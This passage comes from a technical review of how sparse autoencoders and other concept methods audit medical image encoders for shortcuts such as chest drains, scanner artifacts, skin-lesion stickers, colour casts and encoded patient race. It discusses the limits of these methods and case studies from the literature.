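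stability = the highest possible value of (1/m) Σᵢ vᵢ · v′π(i)

over all one-to-one pairings π. Two identical dictionaries score 1. Top-k SAEs trained on DINOv2 scored about 0.5 when only the random seed differed. In one example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" had no counterpart in another run with a similarity above 0.58.

We can't tell from an average score of 0.5 how many features survive. Fel and colleagues interpret it, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts survive and the rest are new, but the average would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees.

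*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compared how matched features affect an encoder's output. Li removed a feature from the activations of DINOv2 or SigLIP, an image-text encoder similar to CLIP, and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the feature's partner from an SAE trained with another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, so the agreement was not due to chance. The lowest pass rates may partly reflect the small training set of 4,000 images.

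Similar directions are not enough for a pair to pass, because two features can point the same way but be active on different parts of a picture. At the layer where Li removed the features, the relative difference between them is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ measures how well their amounts agree across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall amounts. Suppose c is 0.96, r is 1 and ρ is 0.7. The difference is then 0.66, well above Li's limit of 0.25, although the directions are almost the same. Applying this limit at the layer correctly predicted the result of the full test for at least 98.7% of pairs.

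Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs to reduce instability. Each direction in an archetypal SAE must be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, whereas an ordinary SAE lets directions point anywhere. This rules out many alternative dictionaries. A relaxed version allows small deviations from the rule and reproduces activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Fel and colleagues found that the constraint made dictionaries much more stable, but Li cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that traced this stability to how the SAEs were initialized and to the metric used to score it. Even a stable SAE may learn the same wrong features in every training run.

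Instability across training runs can cause both kinds of error. An auditor who trains only one SAE may miss a shortcut that would have had its own feature in another run, or may report a quirk of that run as one of the encoder's concepts. Pooling the features from several runs would reduce the first risk but give the auditor more features to check. Instability is less of a problem for ablation results, because if removing a direction changes a detector's diagnoses, the detector is sensitive to that direction even if no other SAE contains it.

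### Features that miss some instances of their concept

An SAE may split one concept across several features. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly, which might activate one feature for stripes and another for bellies, so they built a small group of features for each label. Their program picks the feature that best matches the labelled pictures, sets aside the pictures it covers, and looks for another feature that matches the rest. It stops when the F1 score no longer improves. Groups of up to three features consistently matched the labels better than single features. When they raised the limit to 20, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five features.

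Even these groups did much worse than linear probes trained on the original embeddings. The embeddings therefore contain information about the labelled concepts that small groups of features don't capture. An auditor who already suspects drains should fit a probe rather than rely on finding a drain feature.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for tubes in general and another for chest drains. Every drain is a tube, so a radiograph with a drain could activate both. But the SAE is trained for sparsity, and it can activate one fewer feature by building the "tube" part into the drain direction. The tube feature then does not activate on drains, although its top images all show tubes. An auditor who measured the effect of tubes with this feature alone would leave out the drains.

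The standard test for absorption comes from language models, where every word has a known first letter. As described in *Tree SAE* (2026), the test finds the features that best detect a given first letter and counts the words on which they fail. It treats a letter as split if adding another feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. *C²R* (2026) reduced absorption by changing how SAEs train, but only on language models. Few image collections have labels complete enough for a similar test.

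Similar concepts cause another problem. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that an ordinary SAE calculates the amounts of all its directions in one step, which works reliably only if the directions are nearly perpendicular. For example, if the directions are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the activation (3, 0.9) is 3 times the first plus 0.9 times the third. Its dot products with the directions are 3, 2.94 and 0.9, so an SAE that kept the two highest would choose the first and second and miss the third.

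Their alternative, based on an older algorithm called matching pursuit, chooses one direction at a time. It picks (1, 0), subtracts its contribution and compares the remainder, (0, 0.9), with the dictionary again. The third direction now scores highest. Costa and colleagues ran their main tests on small images of handwritten digits. Chiaburu and colleagues later tried the method on larger encoders, where it got the highest description score in six of nine comparisons. It also used far fewer features per patch than the other designs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing features one at a time.

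Top-k SAEs can also drop a feature because of a tiny change in the input. Suppose k is 64, the drain feature ranks 64th with a score of 0.412, and the next feature scores 0.409. Brightening the radiograph slightly could reverse their order and switch the drain feature off, even though the drain is still visible.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied this effect in language models. They reworded texts without changing their meaning and measured how often features active on the original stayed active on the new version. For rare features in GPT-2, the rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as k rose from 32 to 128. A higher k keeps more features, but it moves the cutoff to a range where many features have nearly equal scores. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after rewording, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. A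 training method that penalised such changes in the ranking of features raised the rate for rare features by 8.8 percentage points.

The vision studies here report no comparable figures, but Klotz and colleagues found a related pattern. With a dictionary of 1,024 features, agreement with the bird labels peaked when k was 16 or 32 and fell sharply at higher values of k.

Some rare concepts never get a feature. Purple underparts appear in very few of the bird photographs, and none of the top four images for the best-matching features showed them. Korznikov and colleagues saw the same bias against rare features in artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most common, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%.

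Any of these failures can make an auditor miss a shortcut or underestimate how many patients it affects. A low reconstruction error does not rule out either problem, because a rare shortcut contributes very little to the error.

### Features with the wrong label

The label that a program such as SemanticLens gives a feature depends on both the feature and what the labelling encoder has learned. If radiographs with drains usually had captions that mentioned pneumothorax, that encoder might place pictures of drains close to the word "pneumothorax" and give a drain feature that label. The auditor would then accept the shortcut as legitimate.

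A second labelling encoder is only a partial safeguard, because it may share the association and appear to confirm the label. A labelling encoder that can't recognise drains might choose an unrelated word and cause a false alarm.

Chiaburu and colleagues faced a similar problem with captions. Their language model was given only another model's captions of small sections of the pictures. Shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carried useful information. But a low score could mean that the feature was unclear, the captioner had missed the relevant detail, or the language model had guessed badly. Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the scores with those of 16 people and found a correlation of 0.62 over 14 images. This is weak support for automatic labelling, because the comparison covered only two features, "branches" and "water", and the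 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

They also found that their description score did not correlate with the monosemanticity score, although both are meant to measure whether people can understand a feature. This is a good reason not to rely on either score alone, but it is weaker evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, because the correlations mostly compare three SAE designs, one of which had probably barely learned its directions.

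Even a label based on human annotations can be too broad or wrong. Klotz and colleagues matched one feature to "sports ball", but its top four images all related to tennis, and one showed no ball. A group of features matched to orange upperparts also responded to birds with orange underparts. Some of the human annotations were also wrong, which can make a good feature look bad.

A label also may not show how much of the picture a feature depends on. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that a feature labelled "dog" might respond to a whole dog or only to the texture of fur. They measured a feature's dependence on context by cropping a picture twice, with the second crop shifted by one patch, so that most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels. A feature that responds to local detail should be active on the same patches both times, while one that depends on the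 wider picture may become active on different patches.

In three CLIP models, between 15% and 32% of features fell into the context-dependent group. Removing the local features from the smallest model's activations cut ImageNet accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9%, while removing the context-dependent ones raised it to 75.5%. In the model with the highest resolution, removing either group raised accuracy. Ro and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, so these figures don't show which features an existing classifier uses.

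This distinction matters for labelling methods that crop each top image to its most active part, as SemanticLens does. For a context-dependent feature, the crop may show an arbitrary piece of background. The top images of such features also tended to look less alike, so an auditor might dismiss these features as meaningless, even though one could be a shortcut that affects the whole picture, such as a colour cast.

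### Editing pictures and removing features

Editing a picture tests whether a feature responds to the concept in its label. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as replacing a solid breast pattern with a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. After checking the results, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their score is

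score = Δadd − Δrem

where Δadd is the average change in activity of the features matched to the added attribute, and Δrem is the same for the removed one. Each group counts as 1 if any of its features is active and 0 otherwise. If the "spotted" group switched on in 60% of the pairs and the "solid" group switched off in 50%, with no changes the other way, the score would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. For scenes, only the removal counts.

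Trained SAEs scored well above untrained ones, which scored close to zero. However, as top-k dictionaries for the bird pictures grew, their features matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. In the scenes, a better match with the labels did not predict a better response. For example, a feature for tennis could match the label "sports ball" quite well, but it should stay active when someone removes only the ball.

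After the edits, feature groups matched to unedited attributes also switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Some of these changes may come from the image generator, so an auditor should compare the results with those of placebo edits like Alavi's.

Ablation tests whether the output depends on the feature. It can't confirm the label, because removing a mislabelled feature can change the output just as much. It also needs a comparison with random directions, because Korznikov and colleagues could edit a language model's answers fairly well using them. To test a suspected chest drain feature, an auditor could first edit the drain out of some radiographs and check that the feature switches off. The auditor could then ablate the feature in the original radiographs and check that this lowers the pneumothorax score more than ablating random directions of the same size does.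 If the first check fails, the feature's label is probably wrong. If only the second fails, the encoder represents drains but the detector may not be using this feature, although it could still be detecting drains through others.

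## Devices, markings and colour casts in medical images

Researchers found most of the well-known shortcuts in medical images without concept methods, by testing a detector at another hospital, comparing groups of patients or following up a doctor's suspicion. They have since used concept methods to find some of the same shortcuts and a few new ones.

### The early cases

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, trained a network to detect hip fractures in radiographs. It reached an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test images. They then built a test set in which patients with and without a fracture were similar in personal traits and in how the hospital had processed them, including the type of scanner used. The AUC on this set was 0.52, close to chance. Networks could also identify the scanner model from the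 radiograph almost perfectly. However, the second test set balanced many variables at once, so it doesn't show how much the scanner contributed on its own.

Tests at other hospitals revealed a similar problem in pneumonia detection. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a detector's accuracy varied between hospital systems, as Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) recount in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*. The hospital could be a strong confounder, a factor linked to both the images and the disease.

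Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, and colleagues used clinical knowledge to identify chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax on X-rays. They compared a network's performance on images with and without a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC was 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. A test at another hospital could easily have missed this, because doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains and the shortcut would have worked there too.

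DeGrave and colleagues tested their COVID-19 detectors on images from new hospitals and examined them with explanation methods. The detectors had looked accurate but failed on the new images, and the explanations highlighted text markers and image borders. Many early datasets took COVID-19 patients and other patients from different sources, so anything that identified the source also predicted the disease.

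A detector may lose accuracy at a new hospital because the patients have milder disease or because the hospital defines the disease differently. The drop alone doesn't identify the cause, so auditors still have to work out what the detector was using.

### Hiding the lungs

Auditors can look for a shortcut without naming it by hiding the part of the image that a doctor would examine. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks to detect five conditions, then blacked out either the lungs or everything except the lungs. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better on images with the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs.

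Networks trained on images with the lungs hidden detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74, even when a black rectangle covered the whole area around the lungs. A simple formula based on the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view reached only 0.60, so the networks used information in the rest of the image beyond those three facts.

This is good evidence of useful information outside the lungs, but not all of that information is a shortcut. An enlarged heart lies mostly outside the lung outline, and fluid around the lungs can lie outside it too. The result for pneumonia is harder to explain this way. Blacked-out images also look unlike the full images the network was trained on, which may distort its predictions.

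The same method gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma. On 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, networks performed close to chance when the optic disc was masked, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44 depending on the shape of the mask. With only the disc visible, the AUC was 0.78, higher than the 0.68 for full images.

However, the disc's size was also a possible shortcut, and hiding the disc could not have revealed it. Doctors look at the proportions of structures within the disc, not at its size alone. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the images of just one class, the network trained on discs separated the two classes perfectly.

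### Seventeen probes in MedCLIP

MedCLIP is a CLIP-type encoder for chest X-rays. To see where shortcuts appear inside it, Pedersen and colleagues froze the encoder and attached a linear probe to each of the 16 blocks in its image network and to the final output. They trained the probes separately on three tasks: detecting pneumothorax in the NIH ChestX-ray14 collection, pneumothorax in PadChest, and an enlarged heart in PadChest.

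The design follows an earlier experiment by Boland and colleagues with planted shortcuts. In that experiment, noise spread over the whole image affected early layers, while a red square affected later ones. Pedersen and colleagues expected a drain to behave like the square and a scanner's noise like the planted noise. They measured each probe's confidence as

C = |p − 0.5|

where p is the probability it gives for the disease. A probe that answers 0.5 has zero confidence, and one that answers 0 or 1 has a confidence of 0.5.

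On the NIH images, confidence stayed low through most of the network and then rose from block 13. It reached 0.35–0.41 for patients with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Pedersen and colleagues consider this consistent with a drain shortcut and note that, among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain.

The evidence is weak, though. Confidence rose for patients with a pneumothorax whether or not they had a drain, which would also happen if the late layers just detected the disease. The measure also gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the same value, so high confidence for a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax could mean either a correct negative or a false positive.

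The final probe's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found. Errors in the drain labels may have hidden part of the gap. People had labelled the drains in patients with a pneumothorax, but a network had labelled them in everyone else. The network labelled 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax as having a drain, which seems high, since drains usually treat that condition. Pedersen and colleagues also inspected five images by eye and found drains in three that the network had labelled "no drain".

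In PadChest, the suspected shortcut was the scanner. Confidence in pneumothorax rose as early as block 3, as Pedersen and colleagues expected from their results with planted noise. But one of the two scanner manufacturers accounted for only four of the test patients with a pneumothorax, and its images also carried a printed "R". Because a printed letter is a local mark like the red square, they could not tell which kind of shortcut they were seeing.

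The probe's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.852 on one manufacturer's images and 0.801 on the other's, but 0.875 on all the images together. The combined AUC can exceed both only if the probe tends to score one manufacturer's images higher. Here that would be Philips, whose scanners produced 78 of the 82 images with a pneumothorax. The probe may have detected the scanner or the missing "R", but Philips scanners may also have been used for sicker patients. An auditor could test this by matching patients across scanners, as in the hip-fracture study.

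### An attention head that looks at corner text

Hospitals often print names, codes and side markers in the corners of X-rays. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for the part of an encoder that responds to these markings. They used 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection to examine all 144 attention heads in ViT-Base/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs.

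The one head that stood out put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch, out of 196, in an X-ray with text in the top left corner. An even spread would have put about 0.5% on each patch. In 123 of the 200 images, the head's average attention to that corner was more than twice its average attention to the centre.

The researchers replaced the corner's content with realistic texture copied from its surroundings to check that the content was responsible. The head's attention to the lungs then rose by an average factor of 1.52 in the 123 images and hardly changed in the other 77. The head also focused on the corner in 158 of 200 images from the NIH collection, so the effect was not limited to one archive.

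To test whether a diagnosis depended on this head, Muhumuza and Kalenzi set its output to zero in a similar transformer fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays. They repeated the test with two other unusually focused heads removed as well.

| Heads removed | Diagnoses changed, corner-focused images | Diagnoses changed, other images |
|---|---|---|
| The corner-reading head | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| All three heads | 9.8% | 11.7% |

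If the heads had passed on a shortcut from the corner text, removing them should have changed more diagnoses in the corner-focused images, but it did not. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the signal is real but spread over so many components that removing a few makes no visible difference. That is possible, but the ablation can't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that the classifier barely used the text. Replacing the text and counting the changed diagnoses would be a better test, because it removes the signal from every head at once.

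The head still responded to the corner after the researchers fine-tuned every layer on chest X-rays. Of the 123 images that showed the pattern before fine-tuning, 121 still showed it afterward. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may have reinforced the pattern, but the share of images showing it rose only from 61.5% to 62.5%, or by two images in 200.

### Finding drains without drain labels

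The best evidence that an SAE can lead an auditor to a medical shortcut comes from Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They used RAD-DINO, an encoder for chest X-rays, and 1,152 images from CheXpert. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the other half showed neither, so the drain predicted the disease perfectly.

A linear classifier trained on these images had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, while one trained on data with equal numbers in all four groups reached 56.0%. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so these figures are imprecise, but the gap is large.

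To find the cause, Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the encoder's outputs and kept the 120 features that best separated images with a pneumothorax from those without. A language model described what each feature highlighted and scored the feature from 0 to 10. In one version, the score measured whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and in the other, whether it marked anything that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax.

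Twenty-four features scored at least 8 with the narrow prompt, and 38 did with the broad prompt. Both sets included features for drains crossing the lung. The broad set also included features for heart-monitor leads near the shoulders, printed text at the top of the image and black padding along the bottom.

The researchers checked these lists against the direction in the embeddings that separates images with and without a drain, according to the dataset's labels. From each list, they built a set of eight directions. With the labelled drain direction scaled to length 1, the part of it that these eight directions could reproduce had a length of 0.98. Eight random directions in embeddings of this size would typically reproduce a part of length about 0.10. The SAE and the language model had therefore found nearly the whole drain direction without using drain labels.

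The audit was still easier than a real one. Fel and colleagues built the eight directions from 600 images with equal numbers of patients with and without drains in each disease group, and they needed drain labels to choose those images. They had also made the drain a perfect predictor, so it was bound to be near the top of any list of features that separate the two classes. Training the classifier not to rely on the listed features helped it, but nobody tested separately whether it used the monitor leads, the text or the padding.

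### Stickers in the skin archive

Photographs of skin contain ink, rulers, hair and stickers, and few archives record which images show them. MONET, a CLIP-type encoder, can label these features automatically by scoring how well an image matches a term, such as "asymmetrical" or "ulcer". Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2023) trained it on 105,550 skin images paired with descriptions from the medical literature, in *Fostering transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model*. Dermatologists checked a sample of its labels.

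MONET's developers used it to audit the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which contains more than 70,000 close-up images and is a common source of training data for melanoma detectors. They labelled the images with MONET and checked which concepts were associated with benign or malignant lesions. Lesions with an orange sticker beside them were mostly benign. A likely reason, according to lead developer Chanwoo Kim in the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems*, is that doctors often used these stickers with children, whose lesions tend to be benign. The "orange circular marker" that S²COPE found probably refers to the same stickers.

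*Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models* reports that the links between concepts and malignancy also differed among the archive's sources. A concept that suggests cancer at one clinic may therefore be weak evidence of it at another, and a detector trained on images from the first could fail at the second.

This audit examined only the data, so it shows that a model could have learned to treat stickers as a sign of a benign lesion, but not that any model did. People can run this kind of audit before they train a detector, when it is still easy to remove the images or crop out the stickers.

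Other methods start from the trained detector. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues applied SemanticLens to melanoma classification and compared what the network's neurons represent with the ABCDE rule, a checklist dermatologists use to assess a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. A neuron that strongly affects the "melanoma" score but matches nothing on the checklist is a candidate shortcut. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes a related method by Yan and colleagues that converts a skin-cancer model's features into concept scores so that a user can spot and remove confounders.

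### The red cast in a melanoma classifier

The most complete case, from discovery to repair, is the reddish colour cast that Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues found in a skin-cancer classifier. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP-type encoder for skin lesions, to separate melanoma from other lesions. The training data, from the ISIC 2019 dataset, contained 3,629 melanomas and 4,000 other images.

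They then trained an SAE on skin images and used attribution to rank its features by their contribution to the classifier's output. Two of the most influential features for "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink background. On average, one accounted for 4.9% of the output and the other for 2.8%. Many features add up to the output, so even an influential one can have a small share.

To test whether the classifier used redness, the researchers doubled the red value of every pixel, capping it at the maximum. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on each group.

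| Group | Original images | Red doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Not melanoma | 68.1% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 74.3% | 71.4% |

The average fell by only three points, because most of the errors moved from one group to the other. But the share of melanomas that the classifier missed rose from 19.5% to 40.1%, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have underestimated the problem.

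The direction of the change supports the SAE's explanation, since the red features were evidence against melanoma and adding red produced more "not melanoma" answers. But the edit was crude, because it changed both the lesion and the skin around it, and few clinics would produce photographs that red. Doubling green or blue instead would have shown how much of the effect was specific to redness rather than common to any strong change of colour.

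Dreyer and colleagues repaired the classifier without retraining the encoder or collecting new photographs. First, they located redness in the embeddings. Among images without melanoma, they compared those in which the main red feature was strongly active with those in which it was weak:

u = (average embedding, strong red) − (average embedding, weak red)

Using only images without melanoma kept the difference between the two diagnoses out of u. They then trained a new classifier on shifted embeddings,

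x′ = x + 0.5 × (p − 0.5) × u

where p is a random number between 0 and 1. Each embedding therefore moved towards or away from "red" by up to a quarter of u, whatever its diagnosis.

This works because the shift makes redness an unreliable clue. With classifier weights w, the shift changes the score by 0.5 × (p − 0.5) × (w · u). That change is random, so it can only add errors during training. Making w · u small, which means giving little weight to redness, avoids those errors.

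With the new classifier, doubling the red lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6. This is a fair test of the repair because the researchers trained the classifier on shifted embeddings but tested it on images with altered pixels. Training with larger shifts made the classifier even more stable.

The repair also had the side effect of making the main red feature count slightly in favour of melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues point out that this could be valid if the redness is in the lesion, since some melanomas have little dark pigment and look pink or red. It would not be valid if the redness is in the surrounding skin. The feature's name, "red hue", does not specify where the redness is, so a dermatologist would have to check where in the images the feature responds.

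### CLEAR and the wording of radiology concepts

Radiologists' reports provide a list of concepts for chest X-rays, including many devices. *CLEAR* (2026) describes an encoder trained on about 873,000 X-rays from three US collections. A language model splits each report into short observations, such as "tiny left pleural effusion". Three radiologists checked 50 of the resulting report-observation pairs and rated 97.3% as faithful to the report.

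CLEAR audits a linear classifier built on the encoder by comparing these observations with the classifier's weights and ranking them, much as BEE does with phrases from image captions. If a pneumothorax classifier relied on chest tubes, observations about them should rank high.

The encoder can recognise devices. Its best matches for "pacemaker", "tracheostomy tube" and "central venous catheter" were X-rays that showed them, and a linear classifier for support devices reached an AUC of 0.928 on CheXpert. But the concept phrases often combine a device with a disease, as in "right apical pneumothorax reduced with chest tube in place". If this phrase ranked high for pneumothorax, the reason could be the collapsed lung, which is valid evidence, or the tube, which is a spurious cue. An auditor would need phrases that mention only the device or only the disease, and would then have to confirm the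 result by editing images or comparing groups of patients.

CLEAR's results at different hospitals also show that a change in accuracy reveals little about its cause. Without further training, it detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.879 in a Vietnamese collection and 0.735 in one from Indiana. The first figure is based on 18 cases and the second on 44, but their confidence intervals don't overlap. The Indiana cases could have been subtler or had fewer chest drains, or the label could have been applied differently in the two collections.

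### What SAEs have shown on medical scans

SAEs can also describe how encoders represent CT and MRI scans. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the embeddings that two encoders produced for 909,873 two-dimensional images. The encoders were BiomedParse, which specialises in medical images, and the general-purpose DINOv3.

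They first tested how much information a few features retain. On tasks such as recognising which organs are in an image, classifiers that used BiomedParse's full embeddings had an average AUC of 0.907. Classifiers that used only ten SAE features reached 87.8% of that, or about 0.80. This percentage overstates how much was retained, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Of the AUC above chance, the ten features kept about 73% for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3. That is still a lot, given that ten numbers replaced more than a thousand.

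The second test was whether the features were interpretable. For each encoder, a vision-language model described 100 features, using images that strongly activated each one. A separate copy of the model then received the same images and had to pick the right description from five. It succeeded for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The descriptions, which no doctor rated, covered the type of scan, the viewing angle, the part of the body and sometimes the patient's age or sex. The success rate for a typical feature is probably lower, because Wesp and colleagues chose the 100 most coherent features for each encoder.

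Some SAEs reproduced the random embeddings of an untrained encoder almost as accurately as those of BiomedParse, explaining up to 91.5% of the variance. But classifiers that used the resulting features had AUCs of only 0.61–0.65. An SAE may therefore reproduce an encoder's embeddings well but contain little of medical interest.

None of this tests for shortcuts, because the scans covered only normal anatomy and there was no diagnosis for a classifier to predict. But the scans came from ten institutions and had records of the imaging settings, so an auditor could first use them to look for features that track the institution or the settings, then check on a second dataset, with diagnoses, whether a disease classifier uses those features.

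## Age, sex and race in medical encoders

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally can't do. They treated race as a social category and relied on patients' self-reports. Networks trained to predict it reached AUCs of 0.91–0.99 on X-rays, 0.87–0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they also worked on images from other hospitals.

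The researchers tested the obvious explanations for how the networks predicted race, and none accounted for it. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diagnoses predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Bone density differs on average between Black and White patients, but removing that information from the images hardly affected how well the networks predicted race.

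They also failed to trace the signal to one part of the image. When they divided X-rays into a 3 × 3 grid, removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Networks could also predict race from images that kept only coarse structure, and from images that kept only fine texture and showed no recognisable anatomy. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment could still predict race, so differences between hospitals or machines can't be the whole explanation.

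An auditor therefore can't crop race out of an X-ray as if it were a printed label, or check by eye whether an edit has removed it.

### From "encoded" to "biased"

The worry about these results rests on a chain of four claims:

1. The encoder encodes race.
2. A disease classifier built on the encoder uses race.
3. This use leads to worse results for some groups.
4. Removing race from the embeddings would reduce the harm.

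There is plenty of evidence for the first claim, but it is easy to overinterpret. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) froze four networks and trained a new final layer on each to predict race. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing each group from the other two in CheXpert.

| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
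|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detector trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detector trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The third network wasn't trained on X-rays, but a probe could predict race just as well from its embeddings as from those of the disease detectors. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a network learned about race while learning to detect disease. But the embeddings still contain information about race that a classifier could use.

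To investigate whether disease detectors use sex and race, Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together, then examined the main directions in which its embeddings varied. Sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. Learning to predict sex and race didn't improve disease detection. They found no strong evidence that the detectors used race, although some statistical tests linked race to the disease scores. They caution that their plots could miss weak effects.

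With the same cutoff for both groups, a detector tested on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, wrongly labeled 25% of Black patients who had a finding as "no finding", compared with 19% of White patients. The Black patients were younger on average and more often healthy. When the researchers resampled the test images to give the groups similar ages and disease rates, the error rates were 21% for Black patients and 20% for White patients.

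This suggests that most of the gap came from differences between the groups other than race. But the gap can still harm patients. If a detector misses disease more often in younger people, and a hospital's Black patients are younger, it will miss disease more often in that hospital's Black patients. For pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, resampling did not remove the gap. In CheXpert, the detector still found 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

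### Does stronger encoding mean a larger gap?

Brown and colleagues proposed testing for shortcuts by checking whether models that encode a trait more strongly are also less fair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, training 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR with different methods and settings. For each network, they measured how well a probe could predict a trait from the embeddings and the gap in missed diagnoses between groups. The correlation between the two measures was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax.

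This is the best evidence for a link between encoding and unfairness, but it doesn't show that the encoding causes the unfairness. A training method could weaken the encoding of age and narrow the gap for separate reasons.

Kim and colleagues subtracted patient characteristics from the embeddings of frozen chest X-ray encoders and found no such link for race. Probes predicted race with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing race from the embeddings lowered the disease classifiers' AUC by only 0.0015. The classifiers' AUC differed by an average of 0.069 between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups. In the six encoders used for this test, removing race changed the gap from 0.071 to 0.070. They conclude that the gap doesn't come from a direct, linear use of race.

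However, the test could hardly have given a different result. Subtracting race in this way shifts all embeddings from the same racial group by the same amount, so a given linear classifier ranks the patients within each group exactly as before. AUC depends only on this ranking, which can change only if the classifier is retrained.

A detector can miss more sick patients in a group even if its AUC within that group stays the same. Suppose it gives two sick patients scores of 0.70 and 0.60, and two healthy patients from the same group 0.40 and 0.30. If it lowers all four scores by 0.15 because of the patients' race, the AUC within the group is still 1, but with a cutoff of 0.50 the detector misses one of the two sick patients. Comparing missed diagnoses before and after removing race would be a better test of the second and third claims.

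The 0.069 gap is also partly noise. It is the average across findings of the difference between the highest and lowest of four estimates, and some groups were small. When Kim and colleagues averaged over findings first, the groups' AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

Kim and colleagues' more useful result for auditors is that the strength of a trait's association with a finding explained about half the variation in how much classifier performance fell when they removed the trait. They measured this association with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of the finding in patients with and without the trait. Age is more strongly associated with the findings than sex is, which could explain why it mattered more. They suggest using a hospital's own odds ratios to decide which traits to test first, but they had no second hospital with the medical records needed to check this rule.

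### An audit of CheXzero

Auditors can measure a model's errors by group without knowing how it uses race. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) that classifiers trained on several large collections of chest X-rays more often missed disease in under-served groups. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues ran a similar audit on CheXzero, a CLIP-type encoder trained on MIMIC-CXR images and reports without disease labels. It diagnoses disease by comparing an X-ray with phrases such as "the patient has pneumonia".

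The table shows which patient groups in MIMIC-CXR had higher rates of the model answering "no finding" when the patient had a finding, and how many images each group contained.

| More often underdiagnosed | Images | Compared with | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 170,698 | Men | 186,469 |
| Aged 18–40 | 49,353 | Over 80 | 53,935 |
| Black patients | 55,611 | White patients | 218,037 |

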